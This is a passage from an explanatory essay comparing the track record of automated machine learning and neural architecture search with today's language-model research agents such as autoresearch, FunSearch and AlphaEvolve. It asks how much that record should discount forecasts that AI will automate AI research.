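# What the AutoML record implies for forecasts that language-model agents will automate AI research

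## What AutoML automated and what research agents do

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that makes choices people would otherwise make by hand when designing a learning system. It became widely known around 2016, when two researchers at Google used one neural network to design others. Ten years later, AI companies are building research agents, which are language models that repeatedly plan, write and run code, read the results and decide what to do next. Both look for better ways to build AI, largely by trial and error, but their methods differ considerably.

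### Training, hyperparameters and architecture

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program sets the weights automatically. It repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

People pick nearly everything else. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate (how far each nudge goes), the batch size (how much data the program processes before each nudge) and the depth (how many layers the network has). *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen for one small language model. Its depth defaults to 8 layers, with an allowed range of 4 to 24, and the learning rate for its weight matrices defaults to 0.04, with an allowed range of 0.005 to 0.2. Architecture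 is the structure of the network: which kinds of layers it has and which layers feed into which. The two categories overlap, since depth could go under either.

No formula gives the right values, so researchers usually test a choice by training a network with it and scoring the result on validation data, which are examples kept out of training so that the network can't get a good score by memorizing them. Hyperparameter optimization (HPO) automates this process for the settings, and neural architecture search (NAS) automates it for the structure. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), an early survey, divides any NAS method into a search space (the designs it can propose), a search strategy (how it moves through them) and a way of estimating how well a design performs. The scoring procedure is called the evaluator, and it defines what counts as better.

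### A NAS loop from 2016

NAS became famous through a search that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le ran at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and described in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their main test was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs that a network has to sort into ten classes.

A small recurrent network, called the controller, proposes each new network by making design choices one at a time, with each choice depending on the ones before. For each layer, it picks the height and width of the filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It also picks which earlier layers feed into this one. The controller draws every choice from a probability distribution, so it can produce a different network each time.

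Some of these networks don't work because a layer has no input or two layers have incompatible sizes. Zoph and Le wrote fixed rules for such cases in advance, such as padding the smaller layer with zeros.

Next, a program builds the proposed network and trains it from scratch, with 50 passes over 45,000 images. It measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other images. The reward is the cube of the best accuracy from the last five passes. Cubing increases the differences among the better networks.

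The reward then changes the controller. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a learning rule from 1992. For a batch of $m$ networks, each the product of $T$ choices, it moves the controller's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_{(t-1):1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

where $a_t$ is the choice at step $t$, $R_k$ is the reward of network $k$, and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. If a network beats the average, every choice that went into it becomes more likely next time; if it falls short, every one becomes less likely. The rule has no way to tell which of the choices deserved the credit. Only a large number of trials can sort that out.

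Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks in all, 800 at a time, on 800 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI training). Their paper gives no running time, and later accounts differ. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey that draws on a thousand papers, puts it at two weeks. *From Federated Learning to Federated Neural Architecture Search* (2020) gives 22,400 GPU-days, which would be four weeks on 800 chips.

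The search produced a good network, with some human help. Its simplest version found a 15-layer design that misclassified 5.50% of the test images. When two pooling layers were allowed, which shrink the image partway through, it found a 39-layer design with an error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer of that design, and the error fell to 3.65%. A DenseNet, designed by humans the same year, had an error of 3.74%, a difference of nine images in the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set. Another DenseNet in the same table did better than either, at 3.46%, but it used a parameter-saving technique that the search did not, and Zoph and Le don't consider it an exact comparison.

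They also ran the method on language, where the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a network applies again at each word. The best model built from it reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard text collection, against 66.0 for the previous best. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. This was a clearer improvement than on images. When they put the cell into Google's translation system without further tuning, BLEU, the usual score for translation quality, rose by half a point, a gain they called "not huge".

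### An agent loop from 2026

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, published *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small program that lets an agent run experiments overnight. It has three main files. The first, prepare.py, contains the data preparation and the evaluator, and nobody changes it. The second, train.py, contains a small language model and its training code, and is the only file the agent edits. A person writes the third, program.md, which gives the agent instructions in ordinary English.

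The agent, which can be any capable coding model such as Claude or Codex, reads the instructions and the training code, then proposes a change by editing train.py. *Beneath the Diff* (2026), a study of what agents do in this loop, reproduces some of the edits. At iteration 14 of one run, the agent raised a decay setting in the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, from 0.95 to 0.97, which is ordinary HPO. At iteration 27, it replaced one kind of normalization layer, which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady scale, with another. That edit changes the architecture, so it belongs with NAS. An agent in this loop moves freely between the two, and it can also write code that no one listed as an option in advance.

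Training then runs for five minutes of wall-clock time, whatever the edit. The evaluator then computes validation bits per byte (val_bpb), the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen. Lower is better. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so loss per byte remains comparable after a change of vocabulary but loss per token does not. Uncompressed text takes eight bits per byte. Ferreira and colleagues measured Karpathy's starting configuration at about 0.991, so that model could in principle compress the text to roughly an eighth of its size.

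If an edit lowers val_bpb, the agent keeps it. Otherwise, the agent restores the previous version of the file and tries something else. Garry's List quotes Karpathy's description of the agent accumulating the successful edits as commits, or saved versions in the file's history, as it finds better settings. A run that crashes or exhausts the chip's memory counts as a failure, but *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), in its version of the rules, let agents repair an obvious bug and try again. These repairs serve the same purpose as the padding rules in the NAS search, but nobody had to foresee the fault.

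At five minutes per run, a single GPU completes about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Ferreira and colleagues write that in Karpathy's demonstration, the agent brought a model of about 50 million weights to a val_bpb of roughly 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials. That is a little over 1% better than the starting point of 0.991. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, describes a longer and better-known run in which the agent performed 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that helped. Kahn also reports that these changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

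Kahn also points out that the agent was not improving itself. It was adjusting the training code of a different and much smaller model.

| | NAS loop (2016) | autoresearch loop (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | A small recurrent network that starts from random weights | A general language model, already trained on a vast amount of text and code |
| What may change | Filter sizes, filter counts and connections between layers, from fixed lists | Anything in one file of about 630 lines: architecture, optimizer, batch size, training loop |
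| Who scores | A fixed program: accuracy on 5,000 held-out images | A fixed program: val_bpb after five minutes of training |
| What is remembered | The controller's updated weights | The edits that survived, and a log of earlier runs that the agent can read |

The two loops are nearly the same in the scoring row but differ in the other rows. The controller started with no information about neural networks and learned only from 12,800 scores. The language model starts with roughly the knowledge in the published literature, and its weights don't change during the run, so anything it learns overnight is stored in the log and the code.

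The controller also generates each network from scratch and learns as much from bad scores as from good ones, whereas autoresearch starts each edit from the best version so far. This is a form of hill climbing, which is quick and takes little compute but discards changes that would help only in combination with others.

### Tool, assistant, researcher

The claim that AI is automating AI research can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

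The weakest claim is that a tool does one step. Zoph and Le's search is such a tool. They chose the dataset, wrote the lists of options, set the reward and decided at the end to widen the winning network. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) writes that people give predictive models in science the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success, a description that fits Zoph and Le's search well. King, who built the robot scientist Adam in the 2000s, does not count such systems as scientifically autonomous, however valuable their output.

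An assistant can take on a whole task if somebody defines it, and this grade of automation now exists, though unevenly. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) explains the term as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. By November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

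The strongest claim concerns a system that does research unaided, including choosing what to work on. Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 as one that could set its own research questions. Clune (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, presents one attempt, The AI Scientist, which comes up with an idea, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, so this is good evidence that a system can complete the whole process, but weaker evidence that the research is good. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, say that AI can optimize defined metrics, with autoresearch as their example. They call the ability to conduct end-to-end research projects an "obvious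 gap" in the evidence.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same progression among the company's staff. They start by executing tasks that someone else specified (fix this export button), are later given a goal and have to find the method (find out why the network slows down under load), and at the most senior levels decide which problems are worth working on. The company reports that its model Claude can match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals.

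The autoresearch agent is an assistant with an unusually well-defined task. It works through the night unsupervised, but hours without supervision are a poor guide to its grade. OpenAI uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that splits AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate. The agent designs, builds, runs and analyzes within its one file. Karpathy did the deciding beforehand, when he picked the model, the metric and the five-minute limit. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) separates initiative and execution from judgment for this reason, noting that a system can automate research tasks without automating scientific judgment. The top level on its scale of operational autonomy is a system whose results feed back into its next step. The NAS controller of 2016 would qualify by that test alone, even though it did not exercise scientific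 judgment.

The two loops have much in common. Critics immediately told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, and he replied that the old architecture search was far too weak to compare. Quoc Le, one of the inventors of that search, has returned to the problem as a founder of Discovery Loop, a company that wants to automate the whole cycle of proposing, running and learning from experiments, starting with machine learning. In 2016 a version of that cycle used 800 GPUs to produce a network that, after researchers widened it, classified nine more test images correctly than a human design. Can such a modest result help predict what will happen now that a language model proposes the experiments?

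## The argument from the AutoML record, premise by premise

People who doubt that AI will soon automate AI research can point to AutoML as a precedent. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. AutoML paid off modestly compared with what its supporters claimed for it.
2. The reasons are known. People set the search space and the objective, evaluation was costly, and the gains shrank against strong baselines (simple or standard methods, properly tuned and given the same budget).
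3. Those reasons still hold for language-model agents.
4. So forecasts of automated AI research deserve a discount.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If agents have escaped the limits that held AutoML back, the first two premises are true but only of historical interest. If they haven't, the argument holds even if AutoML's record is judged fairly generously, because the same limits apply to agents. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that AutoML fell short at the same kind of work that agents are forecast to do.

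Different people have published different parts of this argument. The first two premises appear in *What is neural architecture search?* (Li and Talwalkar, 2018), published two years after Zoph and Le's search. Li and Talwalkar described the hope that NAS would automatically find better architectures than experts could design. They judged the specialized methods "not ready for primetime just yet", but thought NAS could eventually overtake human designers.

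### Four kinds of payoff

"Payoff" can mean four things here, and the argument tends to slide between them:

- A better score at equal cost: the automated method beats the alternative when both get the same budget.
- Use by practitioners: people who build models actually run the software.
- Components in standard models: something a search found becomes an ordinary part of models, including models whose builders never ran a search.
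- Faster progress of the whole field: AI improves sooner than it would have without the tool.

A tool can do well on one of these and badly on another. Zoph and Le's recurrent cell set a new record on its text benchmark, with a perplexity of 62.4. By the end of 2018, according to figures listed by Li and Talwalkar, a human-designed model had lowered the perplexity on the same text to 54.4, and the best searched model had reached 55.7. Zoph and Le's cell won its original comparison but mattered little on that benchmark afterward.

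Automatic differentiation, by contrast, sped up the field by removing a slow step from everyone's work, not by designing better networks. This software computes gradients, the directions in which training should move the weights. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* says that practitioners used to derive gradients by hand for each family of models, and that Theano, an early program that did it for them, helped open neural networks to a much wider group of people.

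Forecasts of automated AI research concern how fast the field progresses. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines automated AI research and development as any use of AI that accelerates progress in that field. But much of the evidence for premise 1 is about scores. Connecting scores to the field's speed requires further evidence, which neither surveys of who used AutoML nor benchmark tables provide.

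### Searched components in current models

The best argument against premise 1 is that three searches at Google between 2017 and 2023 produced components that people outside the search projects could drop into their own models. Quoc Le worked on all three searches.

The earliest looked for an activation function, a simple formula that a network applies to each number passing through a layer. The usual choice was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Ramachandran, Zoph and Le gave a program about two dozen elementary functions and a short list of ways to combine them. The program tried every small combination. For larger ones, where there were about $10^{12}$ possibilities, it used a controller like the one in the 2016 search. Each candidate got a short training run in a small image network. The winner,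 which they named Swish, was

$$f(x)=x\cdot\sigma(\beta x)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a constant or a trainable value. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by 0.9 points in one network and 0.6 in another.

Swish was not entirely new. With $\beta=1$, it is the function that Elfwing and colleagues had proposed for reinforcement learning, as Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) calls Swish the first activation function to come from an automated search, but credits Elfwing with the $\beta=1$ form.

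Its route into language models went through SwiGLU. A Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, contains feed-forward layers that multiply their input by a matrix, apply an activation function and multiply by a second matrix. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer tried adding a gate, an idea he took from Dauphin and colleagues. The layer makes two different projections of its input and multiplies them together, number by number:

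$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x)=(\mathrm{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV)\,W_2$$

He compared the variants at equal size and equal computation on filling in missing text (lower is better).

| Feed-forward layer | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.677 |
| Swish, no gate | 1.683 |
| Gate with no activation function | 1.648 |
| Gate with Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.636 |
| Gate with GELU, a human-designed function (GEGLU) | 1.633 |

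Swish by itself did no better than ReLU. SwiGLU improved on ReLU by 0.041, but a gate with no activation function gave 0.029 of that. GELU worked as well as Swish in the gate, since the difference of 0.003 is smaller than the usual variation between Shazeer's runs. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reported similar results from a separate retest. The standard Transformer and the Swish version both finished at a loss of 1.865, SwiGLU at 1.806 and GEGLU at 1.807. The Evolved Transformer, a whole architecture found by search, did worse than the standard model, finishing at 1.890.

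SwiGLU is now used almost everywhere. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Mistral among the models that use it, and he considers the change to gated layers more important than the change of activation function. So most leading open models contain a formula that a search found. But if nobody had run the search, they would probably contain the same formula under Elfwing's name, or GELU, and work about as well.

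Shazeer, too, tried a handful of variants and kept the ones that scored well. He offered no explanation for his results and attributed them to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for them as poorly understood. His work therefore doesn't show that people understood what they were doing and the search program didn't.

Squared ReLU is a better example of a real find. For *Primer* (2021), So, Mańke and colleagues searched over programs made of low-level operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Their evolutionary search started with copies of the Transformer, made random changes and kept the better results, trying about 25,000 programs in all. The most useful change it found was to square the output of ReLU. As far as So and colleagues knew, nobody had shown that this helps in Transformers. This change and a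 second one, a small convolution inside the attention layers, accounted for most of the resulting model's gain. At 500 million weights, that model matched a standard Google model while using 4.2 times less training compute.

People had to separate these two changes from the rest of the winning program, which also multiplied some values by −1.12, with no effect, and shared certain weights in a way that generally hurt performance. Squared ReLU beat SwiGLU in So and colleagues' tests, yet SwiGLU became the default. Some large models have used squared ReLU, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 in 2024.

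The last of the three is Lion, an optimizer from *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The search began with AdamW, the standard optimizer, and used about 3,000 days of computing on Google's TPU chips. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, while Lion keeps one and so needs less memory. Lion mixes that average with the new gradient and uses only the sign of the result, so every weight moves by the same amount, apart from the usual weight decay. On one image task it cut pretraining compute by up to a factor of five, but on some large language datasets the difference from AdamW was not statistically significant.

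Google used Lion to train the model that predicts clicks on search advertisements. *OPTScientist* (2026) cites Lion as a practical success of automated discovery. Lion is less established for training language models. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, praises it for being compact and readable but leaves open whether optimizers found on small tasks will transfer to full-scale training.

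These examples are consistent with premise 1, provided that "modestly" doesn't mean "not at all". One function found by search is used in most leading models, but it contributes little that a hand-made function wouldn't. Another is useful, but only a minority choose it. The optimizer has been used in at least one major product. All three are short formulas, and people extracted two of them from messier programs. These are the best cases, so they probably make the record look better than it is.

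### Why the gains were small

Li and Talwalkar gave most of the reasons in premise 2. They noted that NAS wasn't fully automated, because the search spaces relied on "human-designed architectures as starting points". On CIFAR-10, the methods that trained every candidate in full could match human designs, but took more than 1,000 GPU-days. Methods that used less compute had higher error than the best human-designed network in their table. The one real advantage of the searched networks was their smaller size. One of them came within 0.34 percentage points of the best human-designed network's error with about an eighth as many weights.

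So and colleagues add that earlier search spaces were often biased enough that random search performed well in them. If random search works nearly as well as an elaborate search, the people who chose the options deserve most of the credit.

Lion is an exception to the claim about baselines. Chen and colleagues gave both random search and a tuned version of AdamW four times as much compute as their evolutionary search, and the evolutionary search still clearly outperformed them on the small test tasks.

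Their work also complicates the claim about search spaces, because good programs were very rare in the more open space they searched. They tested over two million random programs on a task that needed little compute, and the best was still far worse than AdamW. So and colleagues similarly found that 78% of random programs as long as a Transformer couldn't train for more than five minutes. Both searches worked because they started from existing human designs. The narrow spaces of early NAS limited what it could find, but they also built in knowledge that the search program lacked. A language model already has some of that knowledge, which is the best reason to doubt premise 3.

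### The dispute over autoresearch

The argument about premise 3 became public in March 2026, in Karpathy's exchange with critics of autoresearch. According to Kahn, Karpathy called the old architecture search "totally useless by comparison" because his system used a language model that wrote arbitrary code, learned from earlier experiments and had access to the internet.

Anyone who makes this reply accepts a much harsher version of premise 1 than most critics would. If early NAS was useless, its record was poor, but that record is little evidence about a tool that works differently.

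Karpathy was more careful on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, in the discussion of *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (hopechong, 2026). A user, kraddypatties, had written that the trend "boils down to reinventing hyper-parameter tuning". Karpathy called this "wrong and short-sighted", but conceded that without more specific instructions the agent seemed to default to "something resembling hyperparameter tuning". He had briefly considered calling the project "autotune". Another user, janalsncm, answered that the agent could in theory invent new techniques, but that in practice Bayesian optimization would have found the vast majority of its changes much faster "if properly parameterized". Bayesian optimization is a classical method that uses past results to choose the next settings to try.

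Meeting that last condition takes human work, because someone first has to decide which settings to list. Ferreira and colleagues tested whether classical methods do win once the settings have been listed.

When Karpathy was asked for an example that went beyond tuning, he described a second round of experiments that cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 1.8 hours to 1.65. He had told the agent to look for inspiration in modded-nanogpt, a project devoted to training small models quickly. The agent did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote new architectural code, including a "smear gate" and a "backout" skip connection, which both helped. This is good evidence that the agent can do more than adjust a fixed list of settings, but weaker evidence that it can invent, because Karpathy told it where to look.

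Several papers deny premise 3 more formally. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) contrasts classical AutoML, which searches "an explicitly defined space", with an agent that rewrites the model's code. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) goes further, asserting that conventional AutoML assumes a fixed search space and a black-box evaluator, and that "neither assumption holds" at the frontier of research. That may be true of frontier research, but autoresearch, the system the paper builds on, keeps its evaluator fixed, so the claim is only half true there.

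Xiaoyi Li's *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that completed 10,469 experiments on recognizing collisions in dashcam video. Architectural choices explained 94% of the variation in performance, and hyperparameters within an architecture explained only 6%. Li concludes that the agents were doing genuine architecture search, and reports that they found a combination "no human proposed".

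The 94% shows that architecture mattered a great deal on this task, but not that the agents invented any architectures. They chose from six pretrained feature extractors, five ways of handling time and four ways of pooling the results, which together with the training options made 108,000 combinations. Choosing features trained on video rather than still images had the largest effect. No human had proposed the winning combination, but humans had supplied every part of it, much as Zoph and Le supplied the filter sizes in their search.

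So premise 3 combines several claims, and some can be true while others are false. The claim about search spaces is false for an agent that can rewrite its code, though Li's system shows that people can still restrict an agent to a fixed menu. They may have good reason to do so. *OPTScientist* confines its agents to a purpose-built language for optimizers because unrestricted code search produces too many invalid programs. The claim about objectives remains true of autoresearch, where Karpathy chose the metric.

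### How large a discount

Some people reach a conclusion close to step 4 without mentioning AutoML. Toner and colleagues describe a view that the tasks AI is automating now are "unusually easy to delineate, describe, and assess performance on" compared with the rest of research, so rapid progress only brings the field to the next obstacle sooner. They also describe the opposite view, that each automated task helps to automate the others. They conclude that evidence may not show in advance which view is right, since each side can explain away an unwelcome result.

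*An apple picking model for AI R and D*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more specific estimate. On what it calls a very loose reading of the evidence, agents in March 2026 could advance an optimization problem by about as much as a month of professional effort, and then they stop making progress. The post also says that adding agents helps less than adding people ("two agents are not as good as two humans"). This would be a reason to discount any forecast that multiplies one agent's output by the number of agents a company can run. It is a weaker reason to discount a forecast based on better models, because the post predicts that stronger models or better software around them will get past the point where current agents stop.

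Similarly, the AutoML record bears most directly on forecasts in which agents speed up AI by searching for designs that score better on a fixed metric. An agent could also speed up the field as Theano did, by taking over slow work that every researcher has to do, such as writing experiment code or finding out why a training run crashed. Small gains from architecture search in 2016 are poor evidence about how much agents could help in this second way.

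## Who sets the search space

An agent that can rewrite its training code is not restricted to the fixed lists of options that limited early AutoML. But it is still unlikely to find a permitted design if its search almost never proposes it.

### Counting a small space

A search space is a set of designs, $A$, together with the moves between them. The probability that the search proposes design $a$ next, given the history $h$ of designs it has tried, is $q(a\mid h)$. Two searches over the same set can find quite different designs because their moves differ.

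Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, built a space small enough to count. The search designs a cell, a small module that the finished network repeats many times. Each cell has four nodes, and every earlier node connects to every later one, which makes $4\times 3/2=6$ connections. Each connection carries one of five operations: nothing, an unchanged copy of the input, a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution or 3×3 average pooling. The number of cells is therefore

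$$|A| = 5^6 = 15{,}625$$

If a move replaces the operation on one connection, each cell has $6\times 4=24$ neighbors, and a search can reach any cell from any other in at most six moves. The number of distinct designs is a little lower than the number of codes, since *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) gives an example of two cells with different codes that compute the same thing. Other spaces are far bigger. The one used by DARTS, a popular NAS method, holds about $10^{18}$ architectures according to *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* (2024), because the search designs two cells with about $10^9$ options for each.

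These counts leave out everything people decided beforehand. In NAS-Bench-201, Dong and Yang fixed the training recipe and the network's skeleton, which has an opening convolution followed by three stacks of five identical cells, separated by hand-designed blocks that shrink the image. They gave each cell four nodes so that the search space would include cells resembling the residual block, a successful human design.

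### Why nearly every design was good

Experts filled such spaces with parts and arrangements they knew to work. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, measured how much a search could still improve accuracy. They drew 214 architectures at random from the DARTS space and trained each one fully on CIFAR-10. Accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. A search that always found the best of the 214 would beat a random pick by about half a percentage point on average.

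The researchers then deliberately made the search space worse by replacing its efficient convolutions with plain ones as large as 11×11. Accuracy was only 0.18 points lower for 56 random designs from this space. Most of the quality evidently came from the arrangement that people had designed.

Yang and colleagues compared networks found by eight search methods with networks drawn at random from each method's own search space, using five image datasets. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched networks did worse than the average random one. On CIFAR-10, searching gained at most 0.69 points, while switching from the simplest training recipe to the most elaborate gained more than three. The gain from searching was small partly because CIFAR-10 leaves good networks little room to improve, but gains were mostly small on the other four datasets too.

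Random search does well in these spaces for a simple reason. The 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search* points out that a random search with $k$ tries will on average find a design in the top $100/k$ percent. A hundred tries should reach the top 1%, and if the top 1% is barely better than the average, a cleverer method can add almost nothing.

People also improved the search spaces from one paper to the next. *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (2019) gives the example of PNAS, a search whose designers removed five operations that an earlier search, NASNet, had offered but never selected. Some of the progress that papers attributed to better search algorithms may have come from this kind of pruning.

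### AutoML-Zero

The obvious remedy is to remove the parts designed by experts, and *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) came closest to doing so. It represented a learning algorithm as a program with three functions: Setup prepares the memory, Predict makes a prediction, and Learn updates the memory after receiving the right answer. The instructions could use 65 mathematical operations, most of them at high-school level or below. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

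The search started with empty programs. Each move inserted or deleted one instruction, changed one argument of an instruction, or replaced all the instructions in one function with random ones. After each move, the search tested the new program on small tasks, and better programs were more likely to become parents of later ones.

Good programs were extremely rare. Even for fitting a linear relationship, with only the necessary operations allowed and the program length fixed at the right value, about one random program in $10^7$ beat a standard hand-written method. For some other simple tasks, it was as few as one in $10^{12}$. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

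The search was practical at these odds only because it tested between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second on each processor core. An autoresearch agent would need 95 years on one GPU to run ten million trials at five minutes each.

When Real and colleagues generated data with a two-layer neural network and allowed the operations such a network needs, evolution rediscovered the network and backpropagation, the standard way to compute how its weights should change. They then allowed nearly the full list of operations and set the task of telling apart two classes of real images from CIFAR-10. The best evolved program scored 84.06%, against 82.22% for a two-layer network they designed by hand and tuned with the same total compute. Evolution had found several useful techniques, such as normalizing the gradient and combining weights from different points in training, but researchers already knew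 all of them.

That is impressive for a search that began with nothing, but it was far behind the field in 2020. The programs could not express convolution or batch normalization, both routine in image networks by then. The programs also had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. Real and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of language still carried human bias. They also had to clean up the winning program by hand to understand it.

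The trade-off is easier to see with a formula. Let $f(a)$ be the score of design $a$ and $\tau$ the score that counts as good. The chance that the next proposal is good is

$$\rho=\sum_{a\in A} q(a\mid h)\,\mathbf{1}[f(a)\ge \tau]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals one for a good design and zero otherwise. If $\rho$ stays constant, the search needs about $1/\rho$ proposals to find one. Experts had raised $\rho$ by making $A$ small and filling it with good designs. AutoML-Zero made $A$ large again, and $\rho$ collapsed. The later searches for squared ReLU and Lion avoided the worst of this by starting from human designs. A language model can raise $\rho$ in a different way. It leaves $A$ as large as it likes and changes $q$, because it has learned from published code what kinds of programs tend to work.

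### What people fix when a model writes the code

People have rarely left $A$ completely open, even with language models. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, and applies it to problems such as the cap set problem. The goal in that problem is to find the largest set of points in a grid, with three values per coordinate, such that no three points lie on a line. People wrote the evaluator and a program skeleton that adds points one at a time, always taking the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The model wrote only the function that assigns the priorities. FunSearch started from a function that gave every point the same priority and produced a 512-point set in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

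Romera-Paredes and colleagues concede that a fixed skeleton may rule out some programs. They kept it because it improved the results. Without it, the model rewrote familiar code and had more chances to make a mistake that broke the whole program. The skeleton strongly influences what the model has to find. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) notes that a priority function is good or bad only in combination with a particular solving program.

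*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how, on a related problem, the researchers read a program that FunSearch had found and noticed a symmetry in it. They then restricted the search to symmetric solutions, the same kind of pruning that the PNAS designers did, which led to further improvements. The division of labor persists in *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (November 2026), where the solver, validity check and evaluator are fixed and only the priority function evolves.

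*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which can evolve hundreds of lines of code, compared with 10 to 20 in FunSearch, and needs thousands of samples from the model instead of millions. The user marks the blocks of code that may change, and the rest of the code and the evaluator stay fixed. The user also decides whether the evolving program should be the answer itself, a function that constructs the answer, or an algorithm that searches for it. Novikov and colleagues found that different choices suited different problems.

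According to Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables*, AlphaEvolve can replace one machine learning library with another only if the user puts the import statements inside the marked block. The guide advises writing hard constraints into the fixed code, but warns against constraining the search so tightly that evolution becomes pointless. For example, if the only models allowed are linear regressions with one parameter, an ordinary grid search is enough. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* says its tools for coding assistants have been tested on only one code location at a time.

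| System | What people fix | What the search may change |
|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 | Skeleton, training recipe, list of five operations | The operation on each of six connections |
| AutoML-Zero | Three-function layout, 65 operations, types of memory | Every instruction |
| FunSearch | Evaluator, program skeleton | One short function |
| AlphaEvolve | Evaluator, all code outside the markers, the form of the solution | The marked blocks |
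| autoresearch | Evaluator, data, five-minute limit, written instructions | Anything in one training file |

The autoresearch agent is the least restricted of the systems that work with modern neural networks, but the table shows only what each search may change. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a mathematics project that used AlphaEvolve, distinguishes between the marked block, which defines the available actions, and the prompt, which defines a probability distribution over them. In the notation above, the markers set $A$, while the prompt and the model together set $q$.

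### What agents do with the freedom

To find out what models change in practice, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, collected 121 runs from four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, using five language models. They had another model sort every edit into nine types, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 200 edits.

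Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but architectural edits, which change the program's structure, were more likely to help. Their odds of improving the score were about 1.55 times those of other edits. This doesn't prove that the models should have made more of them, since they may have made them mainly where they were likely to work. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

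Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs and tuned their numerical settings with Bayesian optimization, using 24 evaluations each. In 13 of the 15 cases where they could compare the two, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. The model had written the structure of these programs, so tuning alone didn't produce the result. But much of the model's later work was tuning that a classical method could have done. The tasks in this part of the study were mathematical constructions, and agents that train neural networks may behave differently.

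Li's finding that architecture explained 94% of the variation in the dashcam experiments seems to show the opposite. But those agents, besides choosing from a preset menu, wrote settings files rather than model code, apart from patches for crashed runs. The 94% is also easy to misread as a share of the gains. It comes from an analysis of variance, which divides the spread of scores into differences between architectures and differences within them:

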